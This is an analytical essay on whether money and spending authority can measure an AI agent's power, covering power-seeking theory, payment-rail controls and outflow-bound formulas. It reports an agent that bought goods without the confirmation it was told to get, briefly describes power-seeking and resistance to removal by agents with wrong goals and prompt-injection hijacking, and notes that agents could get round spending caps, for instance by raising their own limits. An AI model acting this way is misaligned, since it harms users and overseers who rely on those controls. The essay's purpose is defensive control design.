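# Money and spending authority as a measure of an AI agent's power

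## What power means for an AI agent and why money is proposed as its measure

An AI agent is a program that takes a goal from a person or an organisation, works out the steps towards it and carries them out with little supervision. Most current agents consist of a large language model with access to tools such as a web browser, an email account and, lately, a means of payment. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a wallet through which the company's agents make purchases for subscribers. A few months earlier, Fortune (2026) reported on PayBox, a wallet from the payments company MoonPay that people load with money and connect to Claude or ChatGPT. Money is easy to count, so the amount an agent controls looks like a convenient measure of how much the agent could do, including the harm it could do if its goal were wrong or if an outsider took over its instructions.

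Suppose a small company runs two agents. One books travel and has a wallet with $100 in it. The other handles IT support and has no wallet, card or budget, but it has the password to the company's systems. Most people would probably say the support agent has more power, because it could read the payroll, send mail in the director's name, lock out the staff, delete the backups or change the account number on outgoing invoices. Measuring power in dollars would rank the booking agent higher, even though it can do only a few things the support agent can't, such as buying someone a train ticket for this afternoon, and can't do those once the $100 is spent.

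Researchers define "agent" differently. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, roughly means a system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and that does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, means a system that makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world, or one close enough to this that the description predicts its behaviour. Carlsmith's looser standard is enough here. A shopping agent plausibly meets it, and applying it doesn't require settling what, if anything, the agent believes. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

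Power, in this literature, is broader than rank or official authority. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The paper first illustrates this with the saying that money is power, then gives the contrasting example of a person in physical restraints, who can pursue hardly any goal. Under this definition, an agent's power does not depend on what it is actually trying to do. The support agent's password counts in full even if the agent's only goal is to close tickets, because the same password would serve many other goals. Carlsmith informally defines power as the type of thing that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives in a given environment. Under that definition, money is itself a form of power, whereas for Turner and colleagues it is something that tends to increase an agent's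 power. Their definition is better here because it leaves open how much a given sum increases power, and for whom.

### Why researchers want to limit an agent's power

An agent that plans with a reasonably accurate model of the world can work out that more money, computing power or influence over people would help with almost any plan. Carlsmith's list of such resources also includes material goods, infrastructure, energy and skilled labour. An agent with a wrong goal therefore has reason to gather these resources to pursue that goal, and to keep them when people try to take them back, even if nobody programmed it to be greedy. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) retells Marvin Minsky's thought experiment about an agent whose task is to prove a mathematical conjecture. The agent converts the whole planet into computing hardware to raise its odds of finding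 a proof. It competes with people because resources are finite, not because it bears them any ill will.

Carlsmith uses an electrical grid to separate the worry that AI will seek power from the ordinary worry that software goes wrong. In his example, an AI system should supply two towns but, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one during certain storms. People may suffer badly, but the system's existing control over the grid limits the damage, and engineers can remove the system once they notice the problem. If the system hacked into outside computers to improve its calculations, or resisted removal, the damage it could do would start to grow.

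Researchers disagree about how strongly real agents will tend to seek power. Carlsmith treats the link between wrong goals and power-seeking as an empirical claim, and allows that training might produce systems that never consider such plans. Some critics point out that many intelligent humans have little desire for power. Carlsmith replies that this desire depends on how much effort power takes to get. Few people will devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street for a billion-dollar cheque. Tarsney cites two philosophers, Gallow and Thorstad, who find the existing arguments for a general tendency to seek power unconvincing. Tarsney defends the basic idea of such a tendency but doubts how much behaviour it predicts.

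The case for keeping an agent's power small seems to hold whoever is right about this. An agent that reads web pages and email can treat text planted there by an attacker as an instruction. This is known as prompt injection, and it lets the attacker do whatever the agent can do. Even an agent that has never sought anything beyond its task is dangerous in those circumstances if somebody has given it a great deal of power.

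### Why a proxy is needed

Capping an agent's power requires a number for it, and so does Turner's approach of penalising an agent when its ability to complete other tasks changes. Turner and colleagues define power as, roughly, the average over many possible goals of how well a perfect planner could do from the agent's current position, and they calculate it exactly for small diagrams of states and arrows. Calculating it for the support agent would require mapping every state that the company's systems, staff and customers could be in, estimating how each possible action changes that state, deciding how much weight each possible goal deserves, and finding the best plan for every goal. Turner and colleagues concede, about a closely related quantity, that computing the best plan for even one goal is hard, and there are uncountably many goals. Because the basic formula assumes perfect planning,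 it also doesn't measure the agent's skill, only its position.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) takes a more practical approach. Empowerment, a concept from information theory related to power, measures how strongly an agent's actions affect the states that follow. Older methods count states and actions one by one, which is infeasible in a large environment. The paper's method, EELMA, compresses the agent's observations into short numerical codes and estimates empowerment from a sample of recorded runs. The estimates stabilized with about half of the recorded data. EELMA can also identify logging in as an influential action, which a count in dollars misses in the case of the support agent.

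However, measuring empowerment requires recordings of the agent at work, which an operator who must set a limit before deployment may not have. It also misses indirect influence, such as an agent's effect on what other agents believe and decide. And high empowerment did not always go with success. On a simulated shopping site, the hard part was reasoning rather than reaching the right page. In a Reddit environment, an agent running a Qwen model left for other sites, where it had real control that didn't help with its task. That last result is a defect if the aim is to predict task performance, but less clearly one if the concern is power, because the agent did have that control.

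Operators who cannot run such a procedure on every agent will instead use a proxy, an easily measured substitute for something hard to measure. One such proxy is a monetary count, which is any measure of an agent's power in units of money.

### What recommends money

Money is usually discussed as a way to control AI agents rather than to measure their power. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton's post on the Bank of England's staff blog, proposes using the payment system for this purpose. But a spending cap works as a cap on power only if an agent's power rises and falls, at least roughly, with the money it can spend. Anyone who sets a spending cap to limit power is therefore using money as a measure of power, even if they don't think of it that way.

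The most obvious argument for money is that it can be exchanged for most other useful things. Denton gives the examples of an agent paying humans to do what it cannot, buying computing resources to replicate itself, or advertising on social media to change opinion. Denton also notes that in 2023 GPT-4 hired a person through Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Tarsney classes money with energy and computing power as an all-purpose resource, which raises an agent's chance of success at whatever goal it has, but warns that this involves quite a bit of idealisation. The warning applies to wallets already on sale. A PayBox agent can buy only from merchants set up to deal with agents, so it cannot buy everything a human shopper could with $100.

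Money also has a common unit. Ten dollars in one account and ten in another make twenty, but there is no known way to add the power an agent gets from a password to the power it gets from a list of contacts. Computing power has units too, and Denton observes that governments already treat it as a control point because they can detect it, quantify it and exclude people from it. Those controls mostly apply to the training of large models. An agent makes payments later, once it is deployed, and computing power is one of the things it can buy.

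Spending also leaves a paper trail, because a payment normally passes through a bank, a card network or a public blockchain, each of which keeps a record separate from the agent's own logs. Some newer systems record more than the amount. If a transaction is disputed, records created by Google's Agent Payments Protocol can show what information each participant had, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). Even so, payment records may not show whether the agent bought what the user wanted. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family holiday. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorised every payment and every merchant delivered, so the amounts in the log could be identical to those for the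 holiday the family wanted.

Money's last advantage, perhaps the most important for safety, is that someone other than the agent can cap it or take it away. Denton recounts how a Washington Post journalist's agent, OpenAI's Operator, spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including a $3 priority fee and a $3 tip, without asking for confirmation. The agent could bypass this safeguard because it depended on the agent's own conduct. A payment system can refuse a charge however the agent behaves. Under the arrangement described in Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), users would set spending caps, restrict merchants and require approvals. ChatGPT Wallet keeps the user's card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends placing caps, lists of approved payees and revocation powers as close to the wallet as possible,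 so they hold even if the software coordinating the agent misbehaves.

Money is easier to measure and limit than some other resources. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes an external monitor that tracks an agent's use of resources after each action and halts the agent at a limit, without needing the agent's cooperation. For tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, the monitor can measure a call only after it ends, so a single large call can exceed the whole budget. A purchase usually has a known price beforehand, so a wallet can decline a payment that would exceed the limit. An administrator can also revoke the support agent's password or restrict what it gives access to, but neither step produces a number to compare with the booking agent's $100.

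### Holding, being allowed to spend, and having spent

"How much money does the agent have?" can refer to the agent's balance, its spending authority, or the total it has already spent. The balance is the money in its account or wallet at one moment. Spending authority is everything the agent may pay or commit on its principal's behalf, whether or not it holds the money. A spending limit, which is an enforced cap on payments, often quantifies part of that authority.

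With a simple prepaid wallet, the agent's balance and spending authority are equal. The booking agent starts the week with a balance of $100, authority to spend $100 and no spending. After it buys a $60 train ticket, it has $40, may spend $40 and has spent $60. If the company replaces the wallet with a card that has a $2,000 monthly limit, the balance drops to zero while the authority rises to $2,000. An agent with ChatGPT Wallet is a harder case because a human still approves each purchase, so the amount it can spend without a further human decision is arguably zero. Wagman expects this to change, with humans approving the original instruction instead of each transaction. If that happens, the agent's independent authority will rise sharply even if no money is transferred.

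An agent's power is what it could do next. Its balance and spending authority are measures of this, while its past spending records power it has already used. An agent that has sat idle for a month with a million dollars would score zero on spending for that month. A fall in the balance also doesn't show whether the agent's power has risen or fallen: spending $100 on lunch for a client probably leaves it able to do less, but spending $100 on a month's server rental may leave it able to do more. Past spending does have the practical advantage that receipts can verify it, whereas a measure of authority is accurate only if the rules are read correctly and enforced.

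### Two tests for a monetary count

A good proxy for power should rise when an agent's power rises, and it should be higher for the more powerful of two agents.

When the support agent receives the password, its power increases enormously but every monetary count stays at zero, so these counts fail the rise test. A monetary count can also rise when power does not, as when a principal doubles the balance of an agent that can buy from only one shop and already had enough money for everything in it. For safety, a count that is too low is the more serious error because it can leave a dangerous agent unmonitored, whereas a count that is too high leads to some unnecessary caution.

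A count can pass the rise test for each agent separately and still rank the agents wrongly. Perhaps each extra dollar would make either the booking agent or the support agent a little more powerful. Raising the booking agent's balance from $100 to $500 would then increase its power, but still leave it with far less than the password gives. An operator who reviewed the company's agents from highest balance to lowest would examine the booking agent first.

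The ranking test needs a qualification, because some pairs of agents may have no correct order. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can also predict which situation an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. An agent that finds nearly every outcome acceptable benefits most from being able to rule out a few disasters, while one that finds nearly every outcome poor benefits most from being able to bring about the rare good one. Neither kind of power is greater than the other. Sums of money always have an order, so a monetary count will rank even pairs of agents that have no correct order. It seems fair to fault a count's ranking only where one agent can clearly do more than the other. The company's two agents nearly meet that standard, and they fully meet it if the password also opens the purchasing system, since the support agent could then buy the train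 ticket too.

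## Conditions under which more money means more power

An agent with an extra $100 can usually do more, and if it may leave the money unspent, it seemingly can't do less. This intuition has a short proof, which is probably the best theoretical support for measuring an agent's power by its money. But the proof depends on assumptions about prices, markets, other people and the agent's competence, and several of them are doubtful for a software agent with a wallet.

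### A formula for power

Turner and colleagues model an agent that moves step by step between states. A state is a full description of the agent's situation, including any money it holds. A reward function, written R, gives every state a number and represents a goal: the higher the number, the better the state serves that goal. Their measure of the agent's power in state s, which they write in capitals, is

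POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(R, s, γ) − R(s)]

V(R, s, γ) is the optimal value, the total reward that a perfect planner pursuing R would expect to collect from s onwards. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. E is an average over possible goals, weighted by the probability distribution D. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent already occupies, which it can't control. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the remaining total into an average reward per future step, because the total would tend to grow without limit as γ approached 1.

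Suppose the reward in each state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, independently of the others. An agent stuck forever in one state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can stay there or move to one other state and remain there, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. A third such state would raise it to 3/4 and a fourth to 4/5, so each new option adds less than the one before. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER can never exceed the average reward of the best state in the environment. A bank balance has no such maximum, so POWER can't increase by a fixed amount per dollar at every level of wealth.

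The result depends on the distribution D. If D puts all its weight on the goal of being shut down, the shut-down state has the highest POWER, which doesn't fit the ordinary meaning of power. Turner and colleagues address this by taking a distribution, shuffling which states get which rewards in every possible way, and counting how many of the shuffled versions give each of two states the higher POWER. They prove that if one state's options include a copy of another's, the first state has the higher POWER in at least as many versions as the second, for any starting distribution with bounded rewards.

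### What money can buy

Economists have a similar formula for a shopper. Levin and Milgrom (2004), in *Consumer Theory*, define the indirect utility function, which in slightly different notation is

v(p, m) = max u(x) subject to p·x ≤ m

Here x is a basket, a list of how much of each good the shopper buys. The list of prices is p, so the basket costs p·x, and m is the money available. The function u scores how well each basket serves one particular goal, and v(p, m) is the best score a shopper with that goal can get with m dollars at those prices.

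This gives the value of money for one goal. To turn it into a measure of power, average it over many goals:

Power(m) = E[max u(x) subject to p·x ≤ m]

Like POWER, the shopping version assumes a perfect chooser who picks the best available option for each goal, then averages the scores across goals. The scores need a common scale, say from 0 to 1, because otherwise a goal with scores in the thousands would dominate the average. The shopping version covers only a single trip, so it misses that an agent that rents a server today may be able to earn or do more tomorrow. Treating each purchase as a move to a new state would account for this, but would make the measure as hard to calculate as POWER.

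Levin and Milgrom prove that v stays the same if all prices and the shopper's money double together, so a sum of money is little guide to power without a list of prices. They also prove that v never falls when a price falls. If the price of computing halves, an agent with a $1,000 wallet may be able to do considerably more, while every monetary count stays the same. Those counts then fail the rise test, even though computing is for sale. An operator who leaves a dollar cap unchanged while prices fall is effectively loosening it.

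### Why extra money cannot reduce power under ideal conditions

If prices and everything else stay the same, an agent with $300 can buy every basket that an agent with $100 can buy, and perhaps others. For any given goal, the best basket available for $300 scores at least as high as the best one available for $100. Since this is true of every goal, it is also true of the average, whatever weight each goal has. Power at $300 is therefore at least as great as power at $100, and the same argument works for any other pair of sums.

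The conclusion is only that power doesn't fall as wealth rises. Levin and Milgrom prove the stronger claim that v always rises with wealth, but they must also assume that for any basket there is a slightly different one the shopper would like better. This is plausible for a household but less so for an agent whose only goal is to book the 9.15 train, because more money is no use to it once it has the fare.

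The argument also doesn't show how much power an extra dollar adds. Levin and Milgrom point out that this depends partly on the scale used for the scores. The scores can be rescaled so that the shopper's preferences between baskets stay exactly the same, but the measured value of a little extra wealth drops from positive to zero at a particular point. The argument therefore supports the direction of the effect much more strongly than its size.

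Tarsney argues similarly that free information never shrinks an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. But Tarsney adds that information is never, or almost never, literally free. The same is true of money, since an agent that has to earn $300 gives up time, and perhaps opportunities, to get it. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to a POWER of 2/3, yet the move towards greater POWER is best for only a third of goals. The proof therefore applies to having more money and doesn't imply that getting it is worthwhile.

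### When the assumptions fail

Levin and Milgrom's model assumes, among other things, that every unit of a good costs the same and that shoppers can buy any fraction of a unit. The argument above doesn't depend on either assumption. A bulk discount changes what a basket costs, but anyone who can afford the basket with $100 can still afford it with $300. If goods come only in whole units, power rises in steps as money increases, but it doesn't fall.

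It matters that prices don't depend on the buyer's wealth. If a seller learns that one agent has twice as much money as another and charges it twice as much for everything, the two agents can buy exactly the same things, and the extra money adds no power. If prices more than double, the richer agent can buy less. Such pricing seems most likely when an agent reveals its budget while bargaining.

A second assumption is that the agent can buy everything relevant to its goals. The proof holds without this assumption, because an agent with a million dollars can still do everything it could do with $100. But if some things aren't for sale, money is a less reliable way to compare agents, as in the example of the support agent's password. Power may also stop rising beyond some sum, even if the agent still can't achieve many of its goals.

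The proof also assumes that nobody reacts to the agent's wealth. Suppose the company from the previous section raises its booking agent's wallet from $100 to $10,000 and, because of the larger sum, requires a manager to approve every payment. The agent can no longer buy a $60 train ticket by itself. A larger wallet might also attract attackers, who would gain more from hijacking the agent. In either case, the reaction to the extra money removes options that the poorer agent had.

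Finally, the agent has to choose well. Turner and colleagues note that some sequence of actions would lead a reader of their paper to pick the winning lottery ticket, but that it would be odd to say the reader has the power to win. Their second version of POWER therefore replaces the perfect plan with the best plan the agent actually knows. In their example, an agent can go left, where two final states are easy to find, or right, where there are three final states, but two of them each require one particular action out of a number of possible actions that has ten billion zeros. The original POWER is higher on the right. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find those two states, so in practice it has more power on the left.

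Extra money can leave such an agent worse off. With $100, the booking agent buys the $60 train ticket. With $5,000, it can also afford a fraudulent "lifetime rail pass", and if it can't recognise the fraud, it may end up with no ticket. Turner later showed that many imperfect decision-makers also tend to seek power, but that result is about what agents tend to do, so it doesn't restore the guarantee that more money helps them. An agent's budget also doesn't measure how skilled it is compared with other agents.

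### An example with four goals

Suppose an agent has one of four goals, each equally likely: to send a parcel overnight ($50), obtain a market report ($400), rent a computing cluster for a month ($5,000), or read the company's payroll, which nobody sells. The agent scores 1 if it can achieve its goal and 0 if it can't, so its power is the share of the four goals it can achieve.

| Money | Goals within reach | Power |
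|---|---|---|
| $100 | Parcel | 1/4 |
| $1,000 | Parcel, report | 2/4 |
| $10,000 | Parcel, report, cluster | 3/4 |
| No limit | Parcel, report, cluster | 3/4 |

The agent has only one of the goals, so their costs aren't added together. With $400 it has a power of 2/4 because it can buy either the parcel or the report, even though buying both would cost $450.

Power here rises in steps. It stays the same between $400 and $4,999, although the money increases more than twelvefold, and then one more dollar adds a quarter. Above $5,000 it never rises again, so a spending cap of $6,000 gives an agent as much power as a cap of $6 million. With thousands of goals at many different prices, the steps would be smaller and the curve would look smoother, but the ceiling would remain as long as some goals were not for sale.

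Suppose one agent has $100 and free access to the market report, because the company already subscribes to it, while another has $300 and no subscription. The agent with $100 can achieve the parcel goal or the report goal, so its power is 2/4. The agent with $300 can achieve only the parcel goal, so its power is 1/4. The agent with $300 therefore has three times as much money as the other but half as much power.

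Counting the subscription at its $400 price would correct the ranking here, since the first agent would then have $500 in cash and access, but this method doesn't work in general. An agent with $4,700 in cash and the subscription would count as having $5,100, yet it could not rent the cluster for $5,000 because it can't spend a subscription. Access to the payroll can't be counted this way either, because it has no price.

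The agent with the subscription is at least as powerful as the other whatever the weights, because it can achieve everything the other can, plus the report. Other rankings can change with the weights. With equal weights, an agent with $1,000 has a power of 2/4, and an agent that has no money but can read the payroll has a power of 1/4. If the payroll goal had a weight of 60 per cent, the agent without money would have a power of 0.6 and the agent with $1,000 would have at most 0.4.

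### Comparing positions without choosing weights

Tarsney defines four senses in which position A may give more power than position B. With these relations, one can say that one agent has more power than another without first deciding how much each goal matters. Tarsney describes an agent's position by all the lotteries it could bring about through its choice of strategy, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible final outcomes. The last column of the table describes an agent that chooses between A and B, maximises its expected utility and has unknown goals. "Unknown" means that no outcome is favoured in advance, no set of preferences is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

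| Relation | A gives more power than B when | Choice of an agent with unknown goals |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | More likely to choose A |
| Interiority | Every lottery in B lies strictly inside A's set, so A offers slight changes to it in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | A offers more than B once the outcomes swap labels in some way | At least as likely to choose A as B |
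| Permuted interiority | B's lotteries lie strictly inside A's set once the outcomes swap labels in some way | More likely to choose A |

The two permuted relations allow comparisons between agents that can do different things. A wallet that can buy any one of three train tickets doesn't include a wallet that can buy only a bus ticket, but it would if the bus ticket were swapped for one of the train tickets. This seems a reasonable way to count three options as more than one, although it ignores how much each option matters. The guarantees are also weaker. Tarsney gives a case in which A has more power than B by permuted inclusion, but an agent with unknown goals is equally likely to choose either position.

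Tarsney suggests that money fits the strongest relation, interiority, but only with the idealisation already mentioned. The four-goal example shows how much idealisation this takes. Raising an agent's money from $100 to $1,000 helps if its goal is the market report. It does nothing if the goal is the parcel, which the agent could already afford, or the payroll, which it still can't afford. The increase therefore satisfies inclusion but not interiority. A further increase from $1,000 to $2,000 satisfies neither, because the agent's options stay the same.

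Interiority requires that extra money improve the agent's chances whatever its goal. Extra money can't do this if the agent can already achieve some goal for certain, or if money can't affect some outcome at all. Money probably comes closest to meeting the requirement in open-ended contests such as advertising campaigns, where success is never certain and another dollar always helps a little.

The difference between interiority and inclusion affects how hard an agent might try to get money. If a richer position is better in the sense of interiority, any agent with real preferences would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. If it is better only by inclusion, only some agents would accept such a risk. Tarsney also expects few real choices to satisfy either relation, because most close off some possibilities while opening others. For example, an agent might gain a budget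 but lose a login.

### Money as permission

One explanation of why money gives an agent options comes from a debate in political philosophy about whether poor people lack freedom or only the means to use it. Isaiah Berlin and John Rawls held that poverty leaves freedom itself intact. Cohen, in *Freedom and Money*, argues that they were wrong even if freedom is simply the absence of interference by other people.

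Cohen gives the example of a woman who is too poor to visit her sister in Glasgow. She is able to walk to the platform and board the train, but staff will block her way or put her off the train if she has no ticket. If she tries to take a sweater from Selfridge's without paying, someone will stop her outside and take it back. Money would remove this interference, so Cohen concludes that it gives her freedom, not merely the ability to use a freedom she already had.

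Cohen then imagines a society without money, in which the state owns everything and issues tickets that list what each person may do. A ticket might permit one combination of actions or another, but not both. Cohen argues that a sum of money works as a very general ticket of this kind. This is close to the economist's budget, which lets the agent choose any one basket that costs no more than m.

Cohen accepts that money alone is not enough to buy something, because a buyer also needs information, a willing seller and the legal capacity to make a contract. Cohen thinks these requirements barely limit the freedom that money gives people in a market economy, since shops rarely turn away customers who can pay. That seems too optimistic for an AI agent with a restricted wallet such as PayBox, because the agent may have more trouble finding a willing seller than getting the money.

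Cohen also considers the objection that wealth brings burdens such as begging letters and the risk of kidnapping. He replies that these are further effects of being rich, and that money in itself still confers freedom. This is a fair defence of a claim about what money is, but it doesn't help someone who uses a balance to estimate what an agent can actually do, because that estimate must include how others react to the agent's wealth.

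Another objection is that the argument isn't specifically about money. *More on Property, Freedom, and Coercion*, an essay from an online exchange about Cohen's argument, grants that the point concerns property claims in general. The conductor can eject the woman because the train belongs to someone else, and money is one way to get the owner's consent. Cohen largely agrees about property, and extends the point with an example of two travellers who can't board a plane, one because she has no passport and the other because she has no ticket. In both cases, somebody blocks the traveller's way. The support agent's password is like the passport, because it removes interference that would otherwise keep the agent out of the payroll, and that money for train fares wouldn't remove.

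The most serious objection to measuring freedom in money is that there may be no total amount of freedom to measure. A reply in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service considers a proposal to give disabled people the cash value of a wheelchair instead of the wheelchair, because cash would give them a wider range of options. The reply argues that specific freedoms matter, such as moving about and appearing in public without shame, and that no metric can make sense of increasing freedom in general.

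Turner and colleagues do produce a total, but only after choosing how much each goal counts, and the payroll example shows that a different choice can reverse a ranking. So the objection seems right about many pairs of agents. It is much weaker when one agent can do everything another can and more, because that comparison requires no total. For the agent with $1,000 and the agent that can read the payroll, it is probably more useful to list what each can do and ask which of those actions would cause the most harm.

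## Reading balances, spending limits and approval rules

An agent's account balance is usually easy to look up, but how much the agent can spend depends on who can refuse a payment and when. This varies between payment rails (the systems that move money, such as card networks and blockchains). The booking agent's $60 train ticket illustrates these differences.

### Paying by card

The payments company Stripe runs a consumer wallet, Link, that lets an agent pay with its user's saved cards. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, reported in October that about 200 agents used it, including Meta's Muse. According to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, the agent first sends Link a spend request with the amount, the seller and a description of at least 100 characters. The user has 30 minutes to approve or deny it. If the user approves, Link gives the agent a single-use card number to enter on the seller's checkout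 page, so the agent never sees the user's real card number.

Several parties can stop the ticket purchase. Link can impose limits per transaction, per day and per 30 days. The user can deny the request or ignore it until it expires. The seller's website may block automated buyers, and the card issuer may decline the charge. If a booking fee raises the price to $64, the agent has to ask the user again, because the approval covered only $60. Link records the request, the user's answer, the outcome of the payment, any refund, and the issuer's reason if it declines the charge.

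A user's approval in Link covers an amount rather than a specific item. Link holds users responsible even if the agent accidentally buys a different product from the one it showed them, so a user who approves $60 for a ticket to Leeds may have to pay for one to Leicester.

Approval of each purchase still seems to be the normal arrangement for Stripe's Link wallet, though perhaps no longer the only one. At the wallet's launch, Hill wrote in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that a person had to review each request, and that Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and choose when agents could act alone. According to Link's help page in late 2026, each purchase still requires a passkey, face scan or fingerprint, so that only a human can approve it. But the product page, *Give your agent a wallet you control*, offers users a choice between approving each amount and approving a budget.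 A user who approves a $500 budget raises what the agent can spend on its own from zero to $500.

At Mercury, which provides accounts and cards to businesses, nobody approves an agent's individual transactions, and the system automatically declines any outside the company's rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026). Mercury's *Agent cards* explains that a person creates a virtual card in the app and sets a daily, weekly or monthly limit. The agent then fetches the card number, expiry date and security code itself and can pay online wherever sellers accept Mastercard. Only the seller, the card system's own checks or a freeze on the card can stop a purchase within the company's rules. Mercury logs the amount, the merchant, the date and certain requests for the card's details, but it cannot control how the agent stores those details afterwards.

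Card limits are good but slightly imperfect controls on an agent's spending. Merchants normally collect the money a day or two after the issuer approves a payment, and may collect a different sum. Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, which covers cards that businesses issue to their own agents, gives the example of a $75 authorisation that settles at $92. The business can dispute the extra $17, but only after the merchant has charged it. Mercury's *Adding a merchant lock* warns that a merchant may be able to force a charge through without Mercury's authorisation, even on a card that the customer has restricted to another merchant.

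### Paying with a stablecoin

A stablecoin is a blockchain token designed to hold a fixed price, usually one dollar. Agents can pay with stablecoins through x402, a protocol that the Linux Foundation now hosts, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026). The protocol's name comes from 402, the web's status code for "payment required".

If the train company accepted x402, its server would respond to the agent's ticket request with that code, a price and an address to pay. The agent would ask its wallet to sign an authorisation for $60, then resend the request with the signature attached. The seller would pass the signature to a facilitator, a service that checks it and submits the transfer to the blockchain.

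The main opportunity to refuse a payment comes when the wallet signs it. In the system from Fireblocks, a company that safeguards digital assets, the agent never holds the private key, the secret code that authorises transfers, so it has to ask Fireblocks to sign. The operator can set rules in Fireblocks that cap each payment or the total per hour or day, restrict the recipients, or require a person's approval above a certain amount. The agent's software can also check the balance first, but this only avoids signing payments that the wallet can't cover, so without a rule, a wallet with enough money pays whatever price the merchant quotes.

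After the agent signs a payment, the facilitator can still reject a faulty authorisation, and the transfer will fail if the money is no longer there. Once the transfer settles, nobody can reverse it. It leaves a permanent entry on the blockchain, and the facilitator keeps its own record of the amount, token, status and transaction. Comparing the two records shows whether the payment the agent signed is the one that settled.

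Circle, which issues the dollar stablecoin USDC, sets a default limit of 100 USDC a month on its agent wallets. The booking agent could buy one $60 ticket, but Circle would reject a second in the same month. To change the limit, the owner must set caps per payment, day, week and month, and confirm them with a code that Circle sends by email. Circle also screens transfers against sanctions lists.

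Circle applies the default cap of 100 USDC a month to each blockchain without a custom limit, so an agent with funds on three such blockchains may be able to spend 300 USDC a month. The caps count only USDC and its euro equivalent, EURC, so an operator with $5,000 worth of ether in the same wallet shouldn't assume that the cap covers it.

### Paying under a signed mandate

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds signed evidence of what the user authorised to a payment, while a card network or another payment rail moves the money. When Google first published the protocol in September 2025, this evidence consisted of digital documents called mandates.

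If the user is present, the merchant signs a cart listing the ticket and its price, and the user then signs the same cart. A user who will be away can instead sign an intent mandate in advance, such as one for a Friday morning train to Leeds costing no more than $70. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the issuer that an agent took part and whether the user was present. The user can refuse to sign, the merchant can reject an order that doesn't match the mandate, the company that stores the user's payment details can withhold them, and the issuer can decline the charge.

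Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, note that AP2 ties a mandate to the contents of the transaction with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data behind it. Changing Leeds to Leicester after the user has signed the cart would therefore produce a mismatch. AP2 also returns receipts, and it records more about the user's wishes than an ordinary card payment does.

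But a valid signature doesn't show how many times the agent has already used a mandate. Blackburn and colleagues cite work by Lan and others that adds a rule to AP2 so that an agent can use each mandate only once, even when many requests arrive at the same time. Without a check like this, an agent might use a mandate for one $70 ticket to buy several.

### Limits in the instructions and limits in the payment system

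In early 2025, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator only to find cheap eggs, but it bought some for $31 without asking for confirmation. To the grocery delivery service, this would have looked like an ordinary order from a logged-in customer with a saved card, so nothing else stopped the payment once the agent failed to follow its instructions.

The order would have failed with a Link card that required approval of each purchase, because the agent would have had no card number to enter. An enforced cap of $10 would also have stopped it, but a cap of $50 would not. The journalist wanted the agent to find eggs without buying any, which is easy to put in an instruction but hard to express as an amount.

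Instructions can be more precise than enforced limits. An operator can tell an agent to buy a ticket only if the meeting is still on, a condition a bank has no way to check. But the agent may misread or ignore an instruction, or follow an attacker's instead. Fireblocks warns customers that the x402 agent has no spending cap in its own code and advises them to rely on the wallet's rules.

For a monetary count, it makes sense to include only limits that would make an attempted payment fail. If the booking agent's instructions allow $50 a week but its card allows $10,000 a month, its spending authority for safety purposes is $10,000 a month. The instruction probably makes large purchases much less likely, but it doesn't help if someone has hijacked the agent.

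Some systems fall between the two. Stripe's cards for agents let a business's own software approve or decline each charge as it happens, using details such as the order number and the permitted supplier. The software can therefore enforce some instructions about a particular task. But by default it has two seconds to answer, after which Stripe applies the card's default rules. A cautious operator would count whatever those rules allow as part of the agent's spending authority.

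Who can change a limit also matters. Mercury lets only a person raise the limit on an agent card or unfreeze it. Fireblocks recommends that two people approve any change to its rules. Circle's emailed code is a good safeguard unless the agent can read that mailbox, which is quite possible for an assistant that manages its owner's email. With Stripe's business cards, a company can use a secret key to change limits through a programming interface. Stripe suggests having agents watch for unusual purchases and freeze suspicious cards. An agent with the same key could presumably also raise its own limit, which would make the cap little better than an instruction.

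### The most that can leave one account

An outflow bound is the most money that can leave under an agent's authority in a given time without a new human decision. For one account, it is

Outflow bound = min(F, C × k, P × n)

The most an agent can spend over a given time is the smallest of F, C × k and P × n, because its spending has to satisfy all the limits at once. F is the money available during that time, including credit. C is the cap per period and k is the number of periods. P is the cap on a single payment and n is the number of payments the agent can make. If the account lacks one of these caps, the term for that cap is left out.

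A wallet might hold $5,000 and have a $1,000 daily cap, while a card might have no balance, $25,000 of credit and a $10,000 monthly cap. In this example, neither has a cap on single payments.

| | Wallet | Card |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | $5,000 | $0 |
| Outflow bound, one day | min($5,000, $1,000 × 1) = $1,000 | min($25,000, $10,000 × 1) = $10,000 |
| Outflow bound, thirty days | min($5,000, $1,000 × 30) = $5,000 | min($25,000, $10,000 × 1) = $10,000 |

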